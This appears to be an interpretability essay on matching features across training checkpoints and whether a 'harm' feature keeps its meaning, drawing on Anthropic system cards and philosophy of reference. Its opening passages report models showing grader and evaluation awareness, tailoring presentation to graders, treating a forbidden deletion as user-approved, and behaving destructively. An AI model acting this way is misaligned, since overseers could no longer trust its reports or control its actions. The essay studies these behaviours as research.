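Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to advertise its good conduct, flag minor decisions as judgment calls, or say it was following instructions. It also lowered the reward the model earned. The effects were mostly on presentation, and the researchers saw no marked increase in misaligned behavior. But the experiments used one version of the model, not successive snapshots, so they do not show whether the role of grader awareness changed as that awareness grew.

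Methods of measuring the same concept can also disagree. For the related concept of evaluation awareness, the same researchers compared the natural-language descriptions, a set of contrastive directions, and the model's own answers when asked afterwards. All three distinguished tests from real use, but they were only weakly correlated across transcripts. The concept may have several parts, or the measurements may be noisy. Evaluation awareness could therefore increase by one measure but not by another, and reports on different models may not describe quite the same thing. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but this is weak evidence of how any one internal feature developed.

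Newer system cards have moved further towards verbal descriptions. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 and its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for differences between what the model represented internally and what it said. For instance, Opus 5 represented a user as having approved a forbidden deletion when the user had not. These analyses used activations from an early snapshot, so they describe one stage of training and don't show how a feature changed between stages.

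### How far to trust unreplicated reports

These reports study full-sized models and the training the developer actually used, and many of the features concern deception, guilt, risk and refusal, whereas the pretraining studies mostly tracked grammar. No academic study in this area can match that combination. Anthropic also published results that make its methods look worse, including the failed search for grader awareness, which is some reason to think it does not report only its successes.

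Outsiders don't have these models' weights, checkpoints or dictionaries, and nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was and compared it with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not set out to evaluate the models. The UK AI Security Institute tested a snapshot of Opus 5 before release, but Anthropic published only the institute's findings about behavior.

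Selection is also a problem, because a researcher searching a large dictionary will always find some latents that changed and have a striking label. One latent reported for Sonnet 4.5 is numbered 1,016,802, so its dictionary presumably contains more than a million. Ranking latents by size of change limits the choice of examples for Sonnet 4.5, but the examples for Opus 4.6 depend almost entirely on someone's judgment of what was notable. Training a second dictionary with a different seed would show which changes are robust.

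The use of early versions matters much more for claims about the released model than for studying whether features change during training, since an early version is itself a checkpoint. Anthropic believes that destructive behavior became much rarer in the final Mythos Preview, and says that the version it used to study grader awareness differed from the final Mythos 5 in important ways.

The steering results for Sonnet 4.5 deserve the most weight, because they include effect sizes, random controls and two snapshots. The claim that features in Mythos Preview often changed their effects is more important if true, but so far the only support for it is Anthropic's own statement. Anthropic could let others check the claim without releasing model weights. For a few named latents, it could publish the inputs that activate each one and its full steering curve at every snapshot, and let an outside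 institute repeat the measurements on its own prompts.

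## What a matched feature shows about reference

Matching a feature across checkpoints compares the network's activity, which doesn't establish the feature's reference, or what it is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, which is what that information is about. A direction in activation space is one example of a vehicle. Crosscoders, fixed dictionaries and labeled directions all match vehicles. Suppose a harm feature forms early in pretraining, a researcher matches it at every later checkpoint, and ablation shows that the final model's refusals depend on it. These results alone don't show that the model still avoids what its developers wanted it to avoid, because that depends on the feature's content.

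An argument from matched vehicles to preserved meaning needs four premises:

1. The match is not an artifact of the dictionary.
2. Features that fire alike on the sampled inputs fire alike on all inputs.
3. Features that fire alike on all inputs are about the same thing.
4. That thing is what the value was first meant to be about.

Comparing checkpoints can provide evidence about the dictionary and about how features fire, but it can't show what anyone meant.

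### Matches that come from the dictionary

A crosscoder can make two different features look like one, and it can also be unclear what has been matched. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" for individual neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits. Two dictionary elements can match even if the directions the network uses differ.

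Some matches are coincidences, especially for rare features. If one latent fires on a single token in the sample and another fires on two tokens, including that one, they correlate at 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.5, although they share only one token. Features for harm or deception are often rare, so researchers should require a minimum number of shared firings.

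The number of candidates also affects how many matches arise by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses work in which researchers proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations, and found that many reported similarities between models disappeared after correcting for this. They compared how whole models organize their inputs, not individual latents, but a larger dictionary likewise offers more candidates for every match. Besides repeating the match with other seeds, researchers can estimate the number of chance matches by shuffling the inputs at one checkpoint and matching again. These checks make the first premise the easiest of the four to test.

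### Plus, quus and the cases nobody sampled

The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, imagined someone who had never added numbers as large as 57. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. Asked for 68 plus 57, the person answers 125. A skeptic then asks how they know that they hadn't always meant "quus" by "plus", where

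x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

By that rule, the answer is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both rules, and any finite list of examples fits infinitely many other rules.

Suppose a harm feature fires on the same 20 tokens at checkpoints A and B. This pattern fits the rule "harm", but it also fits "harm by any means the sample mentions". If the sample contains nothing about extortion with a cloned voice, the feature could follow one rule at A and the other at B without the researcher noticing.

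A network is in one respect easier to study than Kripke's imaginary adder, because its weights determine how a feature would respond to any input, and researchers can run that input to find out. So there is a definite answer to whether two features fire alike on every input, though nobody can try them all. Kripke was asking what makes one way of continuing correct, and that question would remain even if researchers knew how a feature fired on every input.

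A sample can contain little information about a rare feature. Stecher and colleagues compared latents on 20,000 token positions, where a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about 20 times. Suppose that A's feature ignores one kind of text, which accounts for 14% of the firings of B's feature. If the 20 firings were independent, the chance that none of them involved this kind of text would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The real chance is higher because neighboring tokens usually come from the same passage. A random sample of old text also can't include kinds of harm that don't exist yet.

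Barman and colleagues found a real pattern that resembles quus. They tested models on sums with more digits than any in training. Accuracy was almost perfect up to the longest training lengths, then collapsed. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule but made occasional errors should get worse gradually. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because success on longer sums depends heavily on how a model represents the positions of digits. A model might have the right procedure but misidentify those positions.

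Features matched between two checkpoints separated only by light fine-tuning will probably also agree on inputs outside the sample, but features matched between an early pretraining checkpoint and the final one may not. Researchers could search for disagreements, for example by having another model write thousands of borderline cases, keep those on which the two features differ most, and write variations on them. A thorough search that found no disagreement would be much better evidence of agreement than a high correlation on web text.

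### Gavagai and Twin Earth

Even if two features fired alike on every possible input, they might not be about the same thing. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies the example to people and AI systems. It lists some of Quine's alternatives to the obvious translation, "rabbit", such as a temporal stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one. Pointing can't decide between them because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of it, as Quine observes in a passage quoted in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014).

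Most alternatives of this kind wouldn't matter for safety, because a model that avoids causing stages of harm also avoids causing harm. They could matter if the model had to add up harms. A year of pain is one harm but many stages of harm, so a model that counted stages might go to much greater lengths to prevent it than one that counted harms.

More ordinary alternatives are more worrying. Descriptions of harm often come with disapproval, complaints and words such as "victim", so a feature that fires on these descriptions could be about any of those instead. Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that word embeddings, which are vectors representing words, describe the contexts in which those words appear. If something similar is true of a harm feature, it might match perfectly across training checkpoints but be about language rather than harm at every one.

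*Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) argues that a speaker's psychological state does not determine reference either. Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same thoughts about what they call "water", but the person on Earth is referring to H₂O and the duplicate to XYZ.

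Suppose someone trains a language model on each planet's books from before 1750. The books are identical, so with the same starting weights and training procedure, the two networks will be identical too. Every correlation, cosine and causal similarity between matching features will be 1. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) suggests that a model's words may refer to things because of the history of the text it learned from. If so, "water" refers to a different liquid in each model. Saying the same of their internal features is a further step. But *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that the contents of AI systems generally depend on their environment and society, so examining their internals in ever finer detail is the wrong way to find out what those contents are.

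What two checkpoints of a model refer to may depend on different people's usage. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms by "elm" because other people could tell them apart. A model might similarly depend on toxicologists to determine which substances count as poisons. If developers continued its pretraining on texts from a profession that uses "harm" in a narrow technical sense, what the model referred to by "harm" could arguably change even if the feature fired in mostly the same cases.

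### What training history could add

Causal theories try to determine what a state is about from what it occurs with. On Fred Dretske's 1981 account, which *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* summarizes, a signal carries information about a property if the two vary together in a lawful way. The difficulty is that such a signal can never misrepresent the property, because the property is present whenever the signal occurs.

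Jerry Fodor described a related difficulty, the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's version, a horse in poor lighting triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. It is then unclear why the state represents dogs rather than "dogs, or horses in poor lighting". The same problem arises if a harm feature also fires on computer manuals that explain how to "kill a process". If the feature later stops firing on them, that change alone doesn't show whether its concept narrowed or the model corrected a mistake.

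Ruth Millikan's teleological theory distinguishes them by appealing to function. Supporters of such theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If evolution selected that state for detecting flies, the frog makes a mistake when it responds to a bee.

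In a neural network, training would do the selecting. Researchers could look for what it selected by measuring where a feature was useful. For each kind of text k, let

Cₖ = average over x in k of [L(x without the latent) − L(x)]

where L is the training loss. Suppose that removing the harm latent raises the loss by 0.02 nats on reports of stabbings but lowers it by 0.01 on computer manuals. Training would then tend to preserve the feature's response to stabbings and weaken its response to manuals. On a teleological theory, the early response to manuals would probably count as a mistake, and its disappearance as a correction, not a change of reference. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement throughout training, since a feature might form because it helped with one kind of text but last because it helped with another.

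However, this history can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together. If every description of harm in the training data also included a complaint, a feature for complaints would have reduced the loss as much as a feature for harm.

A feature's function might also change between pretraining and fine-tuning. Millière and Buckner note that predicting text does not seem suited to giving a model's states the function of representing the world beyond text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some language models can nevertheless represent that world. In a later post, they explain that their most straightforward argument relies on fine-tuning. When fine-tuning favors accurate answers, success depends on facts about the world, so training can select states because they carry information about it. They suggest more tentatively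 that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on board game moves learns to represent the board.

If they are right, a feature could fire on exactly the same inputs in a base model and its chat version, but be about descriptions of harm in the base model and about harm itself in the chat version. We would then miss a change of reference, though a welcome one, if we looked only at the perfect match. The argument is weaker for harm than for facts. The accuracy of an answer about uranium doesn't depend on the people who rate it, but the reward for a harmless answer usually depends on what a person or another model judges to be harmful. Training might therefore give the feature the function of tracking those judgments.

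*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that a component's function depends on how it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the system to do, rather than on its training history. For example, ancient Roman concrete resists seawater because of tiny mineral structures in it. The paper holds that the minerals had the function of forming these structures, although the Romans knew nothing about them. On this view, one feature could have different contents in two uses of the same checkpoint. It might help a medical assistant by detecting injuries and help a customer service system by detecting complaints.

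It is unclear which of these theories is right. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) divides the main principles into those based on information, meaning what makes a state occur, and those based on use, meaning what the state causes. Neither kind is widely accepted as a complete theory. Principles based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Those based on use work better for abstract concepts but often leave their content partly undetermined. Harm seems more like democracy than like something we perceive, such as the edge of an object, so there may be no precise fact about what a harm feature refers to.

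### A stable feature for the wrong thing

Even if a feature has been about the same thing since the start of training, that thing may never have been harm. If the model's refusals first became attached to a feature for complaints, matching that feature perfectly across every checkpoint would show only that the model still avoids complaints. Soares's objection about diamonds and glittering things applies here too.

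The fourth premise is also ambiguous, because "first meant to be about" could describe either the developers' intention or the model's original value. Developers presumably intend "harm" to include kinds of harm they never thought to list. The model's original value might include only whatever its feature responded to when training first rewarded refusals. A matched feature might therefore fully preserve the model's original value without preserving what the developers intended.

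The feature might even be about something for which people have no concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly or wholly alien, because its training history and conditions for success differ so much from ours. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) notes that familiar contents could also arise in alien ways, so even when a feature's content is familiar, the model may not have acquired it as a person would.

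Comparing checkpoints can't rule out any of these possibilities, because a feature for the wrong thing can be just as stable as a feature for the right one. Researchers need a standard outside the model, such as people's considered judgments about particular cases. If the original feature was a poor proxy for harm, the model's developers should hope that later checkpoints don't have a matching feature.

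### When a failed match is harmless

A failed match doesn't show that a feature's reference has changed, either. For example, matching by direction would have lost most of Pythia's long-lived features as they rotated, even though they may still have referred to the same things.

A feature can keep the same reference even when the inputs it fires on change. Putnam points out that an English speaker in 1750 might have called XYZ "water", whereas speakers in 1850 would not have. The meaning of "water" had not changed. At both dates, speakers used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their lakes, but the later speakers knew more about which liquids were the same.

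A harm feature could change in the same way. Suppose that at checkpoint A it does not fire on a child playing near flaking lead paint, but at checkpoint B it does. If the model has only learned that lead damages the brain, it is applying the same concept of harm with better information. If it learned enough toxicology facts like this one, the feature would fail to match.

Humiliation is a harder case because no science determines whether it is the same kind of thing as a broken arm, whereas chemistry does determine which liquids are the same as the water in a lake. If a model starts to treat humiliation as a harm, it might have learned something new about harm, or its concept of harm might have become broader. There may be no fact about which description is correct.

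Researchers can try to distinguish new information from a new standard. They could add to the earlier checkpoint's prompt a statement that lead paint damages children's brains, then measure the harm feature on a later mention of the paint. If the feature now fires, the model probably had the concept already and only lacked the fact. The sentence about brain damage could activate the feature by itself, so a control prompt should attribute the same damage to a different paint.

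### Whether stable use is enough

A developer might reasonably ask why it matters what the feature refers to. If it always fires on the same cases and has the same effects, it will make the same contribution to the model's refusals, whatever it refers to. A chatbot can also help someone commit a poisoning even though its harm feature still refers to harm.

This reply is convincing about Twin Earth, because the two identical networks would behave the same way on the same inputs. It is also convincing about some puzzles for teleological theories, such as Donald Davidson's Swampman, which Landau and Keren discuss. Swampman is an exact duplicate of a person that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp. Classical teleological theories imply that Swampman's thoughts have no content at first, because no history of selection produced them. (On Nicholas Shea's more flexible theory, Swampman can acquire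 content by learning from feedback.) But Swampman would behave just like the original person, and a network whose weights matched a trained model's by accident would be just as dangerous as that model.

Matching a feature across checkpoints does not establish that the model uses it consistently, because its use could still differ in cases nobody sampled, as in Kripke's quus problem. A consistent use can also be the wrong one. A model whose refusals depend on a feature for complaints, rather than one for harm, could be perfectly consistent and still help with any harm that its victims never notice.

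Developers sometimes want a feature's use to change. They would want a harm feature to start firing on lead paint, but not on fair criticism of a company. Both are changes in use, so developers need to explain why only the first is an improvement. The natural explanation is that lead paint really is harmful, which is a claim about what "harm" refers to.

Someone who wants to avoid theories of reference could rely on people's judgments instead. According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own solution was to count a way of extending a word as correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. They point out that a benchmark tests a model only against a fixed record of such judgments. Safety work can therefore probably do without a theory of reference, but it still needs a standard that applies to new cases.

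### A test that separates harm from complaints

To find out what a value is about, researchers need cases in which either its suspected proxy or its intended target is present without the other. Suppose they suspect that a chat model's harm feature responds to things people complain about rather than to harm. They could write a few hundred similarly worded requests for help with activities like the following.

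| | People would complain | Nobody would complain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Selling a tonic that makes buyers violently ill | Selling a popular tonic that slowly damages the kidneys without symptoms |
| Harmless | Closing a busy street for a day to repair a water main | Baking a cake for a neighbor |

Each request should state the relevant facts, so that the model doesn't fail just because it has never heard of the tonic. The researchers would then train the model further on text that describes hidden harms and harmless annoyances but doesn't mention requests or refusals. To check when the model learned the distinction, they could train a separate probe at each checkpoint to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and test it on new requests where the harmful things draw no complaints and the harmless things do. If that probe worked from the start, the model already represented the distinction,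 even if its refusals did not depend on it.

Suppose the feature had these average activities:

| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with complaints | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful, without complaints | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, with complaints | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, without complaints | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The effect of harm on the feature is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Before training, this effect is ½[(1.0 − 0.9) + (0.1 − 0.0)] = 0.1, and the effect of complaints is ½[(1.0 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.0)] = 0.9. After training, the effect of harm is 0.8 and the effect of complaints is 0.2, so the feature has changed from following mainly complaints to following mainly harm.

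This could be almost undetectable in ordinary text. In a sample of 1,000 passages, 48 might contain both harm and complaints, one only harm, one only complaints, and 950 neither. With the activities in the table, the old and new activation patterns would correlate at 0.99, so a researcher would report a nearly perfect match.

The test also has to measure what the feature does. At each checkpoint, researchers would record the refusal rate for each kind of request, ablate the feature's current direction, and record the rate again. They would compare the change in refusal rate with the change from ablating random directions. The next table gives the main possible results after training, assuming that refusals depended on the feature beforehand.

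| The feature follows | Refusals follow | Effect of ablation | What this would show | What would remain undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | Refusals mostly stop | The value now applies to the intended target in these cases | Whether the feature changed its reference or stopped making mistakes |
| Complaints | Complaints | Refusals mostly stop | The value still depends on the proxy, although the model can tell the difference | Whether further training would correct it |
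| Harm | Complaints | Little change | The concept has improved, but refusals no longer depend on it | Which feature they now depend on |
| Complaints | Harm | Little change | Refusals have improved by relying on something else | Whether that other feature is about harm or a better proxy |
| Both | Both | Refusals mostly stop | The feature now covers harmless annoyances as well as hidden harms | Whether it is one broad concept or two that the dictionary has merged |

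Training history might help determine what the feature in the first result was originally about. If its early responses to harmless annoyances tended to increase the training loss, they could count as mistakes under a teleological theory. If they reduced the loss as much as its responses to harm did, the feature was more plausibly about complaints at first.

If the model still helps to sell the tonic that damages kidneys, it might not represent the tonic as harmful, or it might represent it as harmful and help anyway. Millière and Buckner describe a way to test for misrepresentation, using a model that chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. Researchers check whether the model's activations represent the subject as plural, then change them to represent it as singular. If the model then chooses the singular verb, that is evidence that misrepresenting the subject caused the mistake.

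For the tonic, researchers could check whether the harm feature is inactive, then raise it to the level it reaches for the tonic that makes buyers ill. If the model then refused, that would be some evidence of misrepresentation, but raising a direction that simply causes refusals could have the same effect. The evidence would be stronger if the model also answered a neutral question about the tonic's danger more accurately. If the harm feature was already fully active when the model agreed to help, the problem more likely lies in how the model uses the concept.

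Even the best result would not prove that the feature is about harm. All the harmful requests in this example involve damage that a doctor could detect, so a feature for medical damage would also pass the test. Researchers could add harms without medical damage, such as stealing from someone who never finds out, but a feature for some other proxy might still pass. People also keep disagreeing about what counts as harm and correcting one another, so researchers would have to add new cases over time and run them on both old and new checkpoints.
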